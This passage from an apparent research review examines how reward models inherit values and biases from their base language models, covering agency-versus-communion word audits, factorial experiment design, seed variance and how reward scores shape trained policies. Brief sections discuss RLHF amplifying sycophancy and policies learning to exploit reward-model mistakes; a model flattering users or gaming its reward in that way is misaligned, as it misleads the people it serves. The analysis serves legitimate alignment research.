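The pretrained versions, which hadn't been through Google's or Meta's instruction tuning, showed the same interaction (F = 43.2, p < .001). The difference therefore existed before instruction tuning and before anyone trained a reward model on Skywork's preferences. The larger F value for the tuned models doesn't show that tuning strengthened the interaction, since F also depends on how much the results vary between prompts.

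These tests have 208 degrees of freedom, which matches 216 median ranks (54 prompts, two models and two types of word) minus the eight group averages. The large number comes from rewording the prompts. The tests cover only one language model from each family, so extending the result to the rest of the Llama and Gemma families would require testing more models.

### A score for the difference between two language models

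Christian and colleagues compared more models by treating the difference between two language models as a reward. The formula that recovers an implicit reward from a DPO model and its reference model works for any two language models with the same vocabulary. If Gemma assigns probability $p$ to a token and Llama assigns it probability $q$, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is proportional to $\log q - \log p$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

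This raw log-ratio gives high scores to tokens that neither model would use. If Gemma gives a code fragment a probability of $10^{-12}$ and Llama gives it $10^{-9}$, the log-ratio is 6.9. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.02 and Llama gives it 0.30, the log-ratio is only 2.7, although Llama would answer with that word far more often.

The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, to give a mixture-weighted log-ratio:

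$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

For the real word, this is 0.16 × 2.71, or about 0.43. For the piece of code, it is about 0.000000003. Swapping the two models changes the sign but not the size, so one list shows what each model favours relative to the other.

To check that the score could detect a change in values, Christian and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They compared the trained model with the original using eight candidate scores. When the prompts had the same chat format as in training, the mixture-weighted score and three others ranked all ten words in their top ten. Without that format, only the score weighted by the second model's probability did as well as the mixture-weighted score. The researchers preferred the mixture-weighted score because it treats the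 two models symmetrically.

This was an easy test because the altered model had learned to answer with those ten words even on prompts held out from training. It also compared two versions of one model, so it doesn't show whether the score works across model families with different tokenizers.

The original derivation also doesn't apply to the weighted score. Training Gemma on the raw log-ratio would, in theory, turn it into Llama, but training it on the weighted score would not. The weighted score is better understood as a way to rank differences than as a usable reward function.

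### Freedom and love across 21 comparisons

Christian and colleagues used the score to compare Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing" prompt. A lower score means that Gemma favoured the token more relative to Llama. Of all the shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.504, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.386. The double asterisk that starts bold text had the lowest score, at −0.506.

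The two words came from an unrestricted search, which is stronger evidence than a difference found among words chosen in advance. But a language model's probability for a token, unlike a reward model's score, covers every answer that starts with that token. "Un", "Cur" and "Lib" are high on Llama's side of the list and are probably the beginnings of longer words. "Friend" is there too, and could be the start of "friendship", a communion word.

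The researchers then compared each of seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with each of three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. The comparisons reuse the same ten models and a single prompt, but they make it unlikely that the original contrast was specific to the two small models.

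The gap between the words also grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. Christian and colleagues say the effect increases with size, but part of the growth may come from how the score works. When they compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 to 0.83 and then 1.29. The Llama model was the same each time, so the larger Gemma models must have given "Freedom" a lower probability.

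Very small probabilities can have a large effect on the score. If Llama gives a word a probability of 30%, reducing Gemma's from 2% to 0.01% raises the score from 0.43 to 1.20. Most users would never notice that change, which means Gemma uses the word in one answer in 10,000 instead of one in 50. The score may grow with model size only because larger models put more probability on their most likely answer, so the growth isn't good evidence that their values are further apart.

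### What the evidence shows about inheritance

The two GRM models differ even though their developer trained both bases on the same preferences, and the language-model probabilities show a similar difference before that training began. Together, these results are good evidence that reward models inherit some of their preferences from their base models. They don't measure how much of the difference between published reward models is inherited, because preference data and training methods also vary.

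Christian and colleagues go further and attribute the lasting biases to the vast amount of pretraining data. They also argue that filtering this data probably shapes models' values more than people had recognised. That may well be right, since text about freedom and love is an obvious source of associations with those words. But finding the difference in pretrained models shows only that it arose by the end of pretraining. The text may not be the sole cause, because Gemma and Llama also differ in architecture and tokenizer, as do the models in the two cells of the exchange table that exist.

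A single unusual pretraining seed is unlikely to explain a contrast that appears across several sizes in both families, unless the developers trained the smaller models on the larger ones' outputs. The number and width of the layers probably don't explain it either, because they vary with model size within each family while the direction of the contrast stays the same. Design choices that all the models in a family share could still be the cause.

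To isolate the effect of the pretraining text, researchers would have to pretrain one architecture on two collections of text, with the same tokenizer, and then train a reward model from each on the same preference data. Repeating this with a second architecture would fill in all four cells of the table. Pretraining with several seeds per cell would show whether the differences were larger than chance variation between runs.

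## Training reward models to isolate causes

Pretraining new base models is expensive, but researchers can train new reward models from existing base models and choose the combinations themselves. They can then test combinations that nobody had a commercial reason to train, as well as those that developers chose for their published models.

### How a factorial experiment works

In a factorial experiment, the researcher trains reward models for every combination of base model and preference dataset, using several seeds for each combination, or cell. For example, the researcher could cross two base models with two datasets, which makes four cells, and give every reward model a bias score.

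| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset one | 10 | 4 |
| Dataset two | 8 | 5 |

The Llama-based models average 9 and the Gemma-based ones 4.5, so the base effect is 4.5. The models trained on dataset one average 7 and the others 6.5, so the data effect is 0.5. The interaction contrast shows how much the base effect depends on the data:

$$(10 - 4) - (8 - 5) = 3$$

The gap between Llama and Gemma is 3 points wider with dataset one.

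The effect of the training data depends on the base model. Replacing dataset two with dataset one raises the Llama-based model's score by 2 points but lowers the Gemma-based model's by 1. These changes mostly cancel in the average, so a researcher who reported only the average might conclude that the choice of data hardly matters.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. If runs of the same recipe with different seeds have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each cell has $n$ runs, the standard errors are

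$$SE_{\text{base}} = SE_{\text{data}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad SE_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The interaction has a larger standard error because it adds and subtracts four cell averages without dividing by two. With a $\sigma$ of 2 and one run per cell, the standard errors are 2 for the base effect, 2 for the data effect and 4 for the interaction. With five seeds per cell, all three shrink by a factor of √5, to 0.9, 0.9 and 1.8. The base effect of 4.5 would then be clearly distinguishable from chance, but the interaction of 3 would not. Detecting a true interaction of that size 80% of the time would take about 14 seeds per cell, or 56 training runs.

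With one run per cell, standard errors are large and, worse, the researcher can't calculate them, because the experiment provides no way to estimate $\sigma$.

A factorial design still uses every run to estimate both the base effect and the data effect. A researcher who started from Llama with dataset one and changed one ingredient at a time would need only three runs. But each effect would have a standard error of 2.8 instead of 2, and the researcher could not estimate the interaction.

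Extra seeds can't show whether a third base model would behave like either of the first two, and the estimated effect of the base model still reflects every difference between those two.

The researcher must also decide what counts as training two base models in the same way. If both use the same learning rate, it may suit one model better than the other. Tuning the rate for each model avoids this, but the settings then differ, and a model given more trial runs has more chances of a lucky result. The experiments below use both approaches.

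### Llama and Gemma with identical training

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with identical settings, using the Bradley–Terry loss, two epochs, a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16 pairs. The preference data came from two sources with no overlap. One was the cleaned version of Skywork's dataset, which supplied about 77,000 pairs. The other was Unified Feedback, a collection of about 850,000 pairs, from which they used subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs.

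They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran an exhaustive token search on the saved versions. When both were trained on Skywork's data, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher on the "greatest thing" prompt than the Gemma-based one did, and the Gemma-based one ranked communion words higher. The gap was widest at the first saved version, narrowed over the first four, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578.

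The first measurement came after the models had trained on 16,000 pairs. An earlier one would have meant little, because a reward model's head starts out untrained. The gap had stopped narrowing by the fourth saved version, when the models had seen 64,000 pairs and had not yet finished their first pass through the data.

Both models kept changing after step 4,000. The Llama-based model's ranking of tokens at that step had a Kendall's tau of about 0.75 with its final ranking, which means that about one pair of tokens in eight was in a different order by the end. For the Gemma-based model, tau was about 0.85. The later changes therefore affected many tokens without bringing the two models closer on agency and communion. If the learning rate shrank over the run, as is common, smaller updates could also explain some of the levelling off.

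During training on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model's scores rose most for agency words such as "choice" and fell most for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose most for "families" and "marriages" and fell most for "accuracy" and "decision". The data therefore moved the two models in opposite directions, each towards the other. This is an interaction between the base model and the data, so neither alone determines the final ranking.

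The contrast between love and freedom did not reappear at the top of the lists. After training, the Llama-based model's five highest-scoring tokens were "groot", "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination". The Gemma-based model's were two versions of "Wonder", two of "sonder", and "Possibility". The controlled experiment did reproduce the difference between the two categories of words, but "LOVE" was among the top five tokens only for the Llama-based model. The category averages are better evidence because they use many words, but they describe a tendency across a vocabulary and don't predict which answer a model will score highest.

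Christian and colleagues' use of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) may have made the inherited difference more durable. LoRA leaves the base model's weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. For a 3,000 by 3,000 weight matrix, their setting learns 192,000 numbers instead of nine million. Training all the weights might erase more of what the reward model inherits from the base model.

### How much preference data closes the gap

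Christian and colleagues conclude that the source of the data made little difference to the final gap, that more data reduced it, and that roughly 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to mitigate it. The paper reports no repeats with other seeds, so all three conclusions rest on one model per condition. A change between 53,000 and 106,000 pairs could therefore partly reflect chance variation between two runs.

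Mismatched dataset sizes also weaken the comparison of sources. Skywork's data appears only at 77,000 pairs, while the nearest Unified Feedback subsets have 53,000 and 106,000, so a reader has to guess what result a 77,000-pair subset would have given.

The runs with more data also trained for longer. Two epochs on 13,000 pairs take about 1,600 steps, whereas two epochs on 106,000 take about 13,000. The larger runs might have reduced the gap because their preferences were more varied, or because they updated the weights more often. Repeating the small subset until both runs had the same number of steps would help distinguish these explanations. In the Skywork run, thousands of further steps on mostly repeated pairs did not narrow the gap, which hints that more updates alone are not enough.

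The figure of 100,000 doesn't apply to other base models. In an exploratory extension, Christian and colleagues added Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same settings and data. The Qwen-based model leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its difference from the other two models did not narrow during training on Skywork's data, and may have grown. The difference also remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. Preference data, at least in these amounts, does not seem to move every base model towards a common position. The largest subset was an eighth of Unified Feedback, so the same collection could support a much longer test.

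Christian and colleagues also plot the gap between Ray2333's Gemma-based and Llama-based GRM models, which still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. This gap does not belong on the same curve, because another team trained those models on different data, and the GRM method may itself preserve the base model's biases. Training both bases on the same 630,000 pairs, with and without the GRM penalty, would test whether the method has this effect.

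### Forty base models on the same small dataset

Three base models are too few to show how much reward models vary with their base. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using about 4,500 GPU-hours. They measured the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench but not their values.

The researchers ran the experiment with two training methods. In one, the models learned from pairwise preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference with the Bradley–Terry loss. In the other, the models learned to predict HelpSteer2's ratings of several qualities, and the researchers then searched for the best way to combine the ratings into one score. They tried ten learning rates for each base model and training method. In the pairwise version, they saved the model every 20 steps and kept the version most accurate on validation data.

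To limit the effect of size, they compared models within three bands: below 3 billion parameters, from 3 to 6 billion, and above 6 billion. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families consistently did better than their Llama counterparts. The best base models improved on Llama 3.x by 3 to 14%. These gains are relative, so a 14% improvement on a score of 70 would be about 10 points.

Picking the best of many models exaggerates its gain. If a band had 13 equally good base models, and scores varied by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would beat the average by about 1.7 points. The description of the training setup mentions no repeated seeds, so it's hard to say how much of a 3% gain is luck. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a 14% gain, or for the same families doing well under both kinds of training.

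This isolates the effect of choosing a different base model, with everything that comes with it, on one small dataset. Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets might reveal different behaviour, and there is already evidence that they do. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on much larger datasets and tested them on RewardBench 2. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct by about 6 points when both were trained on either of two datasets, but Qwen led by half a point when they were trained on the two combined. The two studies also used different tests, but a developer can't assume that a ranking of base models from one dataset will hold for another.

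### Which stage of post-training matters

Both studies also trained reward models from successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Ai2 turned the pretrained model into Tulu 3 in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Meta separately produced an instruction-tuned version.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench score, Ahrabian and colleagues | RewardBench 2 score, Malik and colleagues |
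|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 83.2 | 72.8 |

The pretrained version came last in both columns. The studies used different preference data, tests and training settings, so their agreement is good evidence that some post-training makes a base model better for reward modelling. Malik and colleagues found the same for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the tuned version scored 73.3 and the pretrained one 68.2.

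The decline after supervised fine-tuning appears only in the first column. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the later stages focus on matching human preferences at a slight cost to other abilities. Reasoning fell the most, from 85.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 78.5 at the end. This surprised them because the last stage was meant to improve maths, but about 69% of RewardBench's reasoning items test code. In the other study, the average stayed flat, though safety fell from 89.8 to 86.4 and maths rose from 57.9 to 61.7. The first result alone is not enough reason for a developer to avoid the later versions of a base model.

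These results don't show which training stage shapes a reward model's values. The Llama and Gemma language models already differed on agency and communion before instruction tuning, but neither study scored its reward models on words related to either.

### Five bases crossed with two datasets

Malik and colleagues came closest to a full factorial design when they trained 120 reward models to study RewardBench 2. They used five base models of similar size: the three stages of Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. From each base, they trained separate models on Tulu's 270,000 preference pairs (labelled by GPT-4o), on Skywork's 80,000 pairs, and on the two sets combined.

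The table uses the published scores to compare the effect of changing the training data with the effect of changing the base model. The second column gives the smallest and largest change among the five base models when Skywork's data replaces Tulu's. The last two columns give the gap between the best and worst base model on each dataset. All figures are in percentage points.

| Skill | Change from using Skywork's data | Gap between bases, Tulu data | Gap between bases, Skywork data |
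|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −12.9 to −8.5 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Staying on topic | +7.4 to +22.4 | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| Safety | +5.2 to +9.1 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Precise instruction following | −6.9 to +6.3 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Maths | −5.5 to +7.1 | 2.8 | 13.7 |

The choice of dataset affected factuality more than the choice of base model did, while both affected safety by similar amounts.

For maths, the average data effect over the five bases is only 0.2 points because, as in the invented example, opposite effects cancel out. Skywork's data raised the score for Qwen and Llama and lowered it for all three versions of Tulu. Malik and colleagues conclude that maths scores depend mainly on the base model. This fits the results on Skywork's data, where Qwen scored 71.6%, almost 5 points ahead of the next base, but on Tulu's data all five bases scored within 3 points of one another.

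The way the researchers chose each cell's result seems to explain this. They trained several models per cell, with different settings and seeds, and reported the one with the highest average score. For Qwen on Tulu's data, that was a model trained for two epochs, which averaged 63.7. A model trained for one epoch averaged 63.4 but scored 70.5% in maths, compared with 64.5% for the reported model. The Llama result on the same data was 63.9% in maths and seems to come from a run with one epoch and the same learning rate. With equal settings, Qwen's lead in maths is therefore 6.6 points instead of 0.6, which supports the paper's conclusion better than its summary table does.

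The number of epochs could also reverse the apparent safety advantage of Skywork's data over Tulu's for the Qwen-based model. That model's reported safety score was 83.6% with Skywork's data. With Tulu's data, it scored 78.4% after two epochs but 88.0% after one.

Reporting the best run also favours cells with more runs. Most of the early tuning used Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning. If results within a cell had a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of nine runs would average about 1.5 points above a typical run, and the best of two about 0.6. Averaging over a fixed number of seeds, with settings chosen in advance, would avoid this problem.

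The paper lists two pairs of models with the same base, data, learning rate and number of epochs, and their overall scores differ by 0.9 and 1.0 points. If the members of each pair differ only by seed, which the paper doesn't state, a rough estimate of the standard deviation between runs is 0.7 points. Scores for single skills probably vary more, because each uses fewer prompts. Differences of 10 points or more in factuality are still far too large and consistent to be random variation between runs.

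### A preference for the base model's own writing

Malik and colleagues also tested which language models' answers these reward models preferred. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had every reward model rank the eight answers to each prompt. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked answers from their own base model or its relatives higher than the other reward models did.

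The eight language models differ in quality, so a high rank alone would not show that a reward model is biased towards one of them. But every reward model scored the same answers, so answer quality can't explain why Qwen-based reward models favoured Qwen's answers more than Llama-based ones did. The difference was small but statistically significant.

When the researchers grouped the reward models by training data, the models still preferred answers from their own base model. Models trained on Tulu's pairs also favoured Tulu's answers more than models trained on Skywork's pairs did, probably because Tulu's dataset includes answers written by Tulu. The base model and the training data therefore both influence a preference that is unrelated to whether an answer is correct.

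### Keeping the base and changing the data

The most direct way to measure a data effect is to keep one base model and train it on different preferences. Malik and colleagues published results for Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning at one learning rate, with one, two and three epochs on each dataset. The table shows the change in percentage points when Skywork's data replaces Tulu's. (The headings in the paper's table of epochs are out of order, but its scores match the main results.)

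| Epochs | Factuality | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.4 | −1.1 | +12.4 | +22.8 |
| 2 | −11.4 | −1.6 | +6.9 | +22.4 |
| 3 | −1.9 | +0.6 | +10.7 | +19.0 |

The advantage in staying on topic hardly depends on the number of epochs, and the effect on maths is always small for this base. The factuality result is less stable and nearly disappears after three epochs. Tulu's dataset is more than three times as large as Skywork's, so training on it for the same number of epochs takes more than three times as many steps. The comparison therefore reflects every difference between the datasets, including size, prompts and the source of the labels.

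The researchers also reversed the preferences in Tulu's data to test the effect of bad labels. Three reward models trained this way from the same base scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, while models trained on the same data without the reversal scored about 50 to 64. Random guessing would score about 25% on most of the test, so the model that scored 6.1 had learned to prefer wrong answers. Bad enough data can outweigh a good base, so any claim that the base matters more than the data applies only to the bases and datasets compared.

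*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined how training data affects what a reward model values. It compared two OpenAssistant reward models built on the same 435-million-parameter DeBERTa model. The developers trained the earlier one on three datasets about answering questions, summarising and following instructions, and the later one on those three plus Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

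GPT-4 Turbo labelled each of the 160,800 pairs of dialogues in Anthropic's dataset for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how much each feature added to a reward model's score with the other features held constant. The regression gave every pair its own intercept, which removes the offset between prompts.

Adding one dataset seems to have reversed the effect of harmlessness on a dialogue's score. Being harmless lowered the score by 0.85 points in the earlier model and raised it by 2.09 in the later one. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Raw points from two models aren't strictly comparable, although the two ranges of scores are similar (about 14 and 15 points). The change of sign for harmlessness, however, doesn't depend on the scale.

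The new data only partly replaced the old preferences. On Anthropic's own pairs, the model's agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%. It switched from disagreement to agreement on 26% of pairs and from agreement to disagreement on 8%. Even after training on that dataset, the later model disagreed with the labels on 26% of pairs.

Noisy labels may explain some of this resistance. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels were partly responsible. An auditor who finds that a reward model hasn't learned the preferences in its training data should check the data before attributing the failure to the base model.

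The comparison holds the base fixed but has only one checkpoint on each side. The later model also had more training, so the study can't show that the content of Anthropic's pairs caused every change. The reversal on harmlessness is the most convincing result, because harmlessness is one of the two things those pairs were meant to teach.

### What a different seed can change

Unlike the experiments described so far, a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues systematically measured variation between seeds. They used T5, an older family of Google language models, and pretrained five copies at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size.

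The 25 models were almost equally accurate, but their choices differed much more. When choosing the best of 16 candidate summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models from the same pretraining run agreed 57% of the time, and two from different pretraining runs agreed 40% of the time. Random choices would match 6% of the time. For helpful dialogue, agreement was 55% within a pretraining run and 44% between runs.

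Changing only the seed used for reward-model training therefore changed the winning summary in 43% of cases. Many of those changes may have been between summaries of nearly equal quality. But the result is a reason for caution about experiments with one run per cell, because two runs of an identical recipe can look the same on average and still disagree on many individual answers.

Varying the pretraining seed added further disagreement. The seed determined both the initial weights and which part of the text collection each copy was trained on, since no copy was trained on all of it. The experiment therefore does not separate the effects of these two factors. Architecture, tokenizer, text collection and preference data were the same for every copy, so none of them can explain the extra disagreement.

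Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the number of candidate summaries a reward model chose from. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose between two, models from other pretraining runs scored its choice an average of 0.15 points lower than it did. With 64 candidates, the gap was 0.53 points. The gap grew in proportion to the gain over an unselected summary, as measured by the model that made the choice. The other models' scores showed about 76% of that gain in both cases.

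Reinforcement learning provides stronger evidence that disagreement grows. The researchers repeatedly sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy during training and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rank correlation between reward models fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak. It was also substantially lower between reward models from different pretraining runs than between those that shared one. The policy was moving towards text unlike the preference data, and the reward models had not been trained to agree on such text.

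These models are small and old by current standards, and the study measured agreement rather than values. It shows that two base models can lead to different choices even if their developers followed the same plan, but it doesn't show how much a modern model's scores for agency or communion would vary between seeds.

### The combination these studies leave out

The five studies cover different parts of the problem.

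| Study | What the researchers compared | What stayed the same | Repeats with other seeds | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Three bases, two data sources, several amounts of data | Loss and settings | None reported | Ranks of agency and communion words |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | 40 bases | Dataset, within each kind of training | None described in the setup | Accuracy |
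| Malik and colleagues | Five bases, two datasets and their combination | Loss and approximate size | Some, with only the best run reported | Accuracy and preference for a model's writing |
| Revel and colleagues | Training with and without one dataset | Base | One checkpoint each | Effect of 19 features on scores |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Pretraining and reward-training seeds | Architecture, text collection and preference data | Five by five | Accuracy and agreement |

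None of these studies trained each of several base models on each of several datasets of equal size, repeated every combination with several seeds, and also measured values. Christian and colleagues came closest on values, and Malik and colleagues on the number of base models and datasets. A study with two base models, two datasets and five seeds would require 20 runs using LoRA on models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, only twice the ten runs that the 2026 comparison of Llama and Gemma needed for its five sets of data.

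Such an experiment would be more informative if the datasets differed in a known way. Skywork's pairs and Unified Feedback differ in many respects, and their developers didn't design either to teach agency or communion. A researcher could instead take one set of prompts and write two answers to each, one stressing independence and the other relationships. One version of the data would always label the independence answer as better, and the other would reverse the labels. Training both bases on different amounts of each version would show how many pairs it takes to overturn a preference inherited from the base, and whether that number is the same for both.

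The effect of pretraining would still be mixed with the effects of each base model's other features. Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained T5 models, so a researcher could train reward models from the five models of one size and measure how much a value score varies when only the pretraining seed differs. If five versions of one small model differed on agency and communion almost as much as Llama and Gemma do, it would be much harder to attribute the difference between those families to their pretraining text.

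## What an audit predicts about language models trained on the reward

Developers and users care more about how an assistant behaves after training on a reward model's scores than about the scores themselves. In 2026, Christian and colleagues wrote that the agency and communion bias "manifests in meaningful differences in downstream LLM behavior". They inferred this from the reward models' ten highest-scoring tokens, which included more agency words for Llama-based models, not from the output of a trained policy.

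The inference from "this reward model prefers X" to "a policy trained on it will do X" depends on four premises:

- The policy's own responses vary in X, so that training has something to select.
- The reward model prefers X in those responses too, and not only in the audit's prompt suite.
- Training goes on long enough for the preference to take effect.
- The penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't cancel the effect.

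### How starting probabilities limit the effect

Applied to two responses to the same prompt, the formula for the optimal policy under a penalty of weight $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose a policy can give only two responses, and the reward model scores the one with X one point higher than the other. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the response with X.

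| Starting probability of X | Optimum with β = 0.5 | Optimum with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 10% | 45% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 69% |

With the stronger penalty, a preference for a response the policy rarely produces has little effect. With the weaker one, the formula predicts a large effect even for the rarest response, but real training may never reach the predicted result. A policy that samples 80,000 responses during training would produce the rarest one about eight times at its initial rate, which gives the optimiser few chances to reinforce it.

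Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change for any number of responses. If a share $p$ of the starting policy's responses to a prompt have X, the optimal policy's share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses with and without X, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the policy almost always or almost never does X.

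When the penalty is strong, the sign of the change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. A weaker penalty gives more influence to the highest scores, so an audit that reports only average score changes can get the direction wrong. Suppose half of a policy's responses flatter the user. Every response without flattery scores 1, while 95% of the flattering ones score 0 and the other 5% score 4. The flattering responses average only 0.2, so an audit of average scores would predict less flattery. With the penalty strength β at 5, the optimal policy does flatter less, in 46% of responses. With β at 1, it flatters more, in 58%.

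In best-of-N sampling, even if the reward model always prefers responses with X, the user sees such a response only if at least one of the N candidates has X. This happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the share of responses with X before selection. With 16 candidates, a trait in 10% of responses could rise to 81%, but a trait in 0.1% could rise only to 1.6%.

### Predicting general quality

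Most tests of how reward models affect policies measure general quality. Malik and colleagues used a supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven public tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. For each of 113 reward models, they then calculated how well the policy would do if that reward model picked its answers. These results correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

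The choice of policy probably strengthened the correlation. The researchers tried stronger policies, but too many of the 16 responses were correct for the choice of reward model to matter much. The correlation shows that the benchmark can predict results when responses vary a lot in quality. A developer with a strong policy may see much smaller differences between reward models.

Malik and colleagues also trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table groups the results by reward model. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable. The starting policy scored 54.1 on the tests used for PPO.

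| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu 3, with training data that included Tulu's | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu 3, with only Skywork's data | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu 3, with reversed preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

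The nine reward models in the first row differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them with PPO scored almost the same. Two of the nine have the same listed recipe, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, so the whole range of policy scores in that row could be chance variation between runs.

The three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 for best-of-16 sampling, but none improved the policy by more than 2.3 points in PPO. One scored 69.4 on the benchmark and produced a policy that scored 56.4, the same as the policy produced by a reward model trained on reversed preferences. The Llama-based model was trained only on Tulu's data, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain its poor result. The gap also remained when the researchers lowered the penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.0325.

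Across all 17 models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72, but it falls to −0.72 when the three trained on reversed preferences are excluded. Both figures depend on which models the researchers included. A developer can use the benchmark to detect very bad reward models, but not to choose among decent ones for PPO without considering the policy.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The mismatch they tested was fairly small, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model. They left out reward models that use a different tokenizer from the policy because combining two tokenizers in PPO is complicated, so the experiment includes no Gemma-based models.

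They advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe rather than simply use its checkpoint. This is a problem for audits of values because a developer who follows the advice will train a new reward model from a different base, and the audited checkpoint's preferences may not carry over to it.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

The penalty weights in these experiments are small. With β at 0.05, a 1-point gap in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by $e^{20}$, about 500 million, at the optimum. Training normally stops long before the policy reaches that optimum, so the result depends on how fast the policy improves as well as on which responses the reward model scores highly.

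*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies what determines the speed. It defines reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. If a policy gives two responses equally often, a reward model that scores them 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25, and one that scores them 0 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.0025. Both have perfect accuracy, but the second gives the policy a much weaker signal.

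Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Variance depends on a reward model's scale, so they put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. ArmoRM stood in for human judgment. Five reward models had learned from ArmoRM's preferences and were 59 to 66% accurate on the language model's responses. A sixth ranked every response exactly as ArmoRM did, but with smaller gaps between scores. The language model improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect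 reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement, while accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28. The second correlation was negative partly because the reward models included a perfectly accurate one designed to have low variance. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy becomes more important in longer training, because a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

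Variance depends on the policy because it covers only the responses that the policy is likely to give. Two reward models might each recognise a different kind of excellent answer and score everything else the same. A policy that sometimes gives the first kind but almost never the second would learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. Another policy could learn faster from the second model. When Razin and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, which reward model gave the best result depended on the policy.

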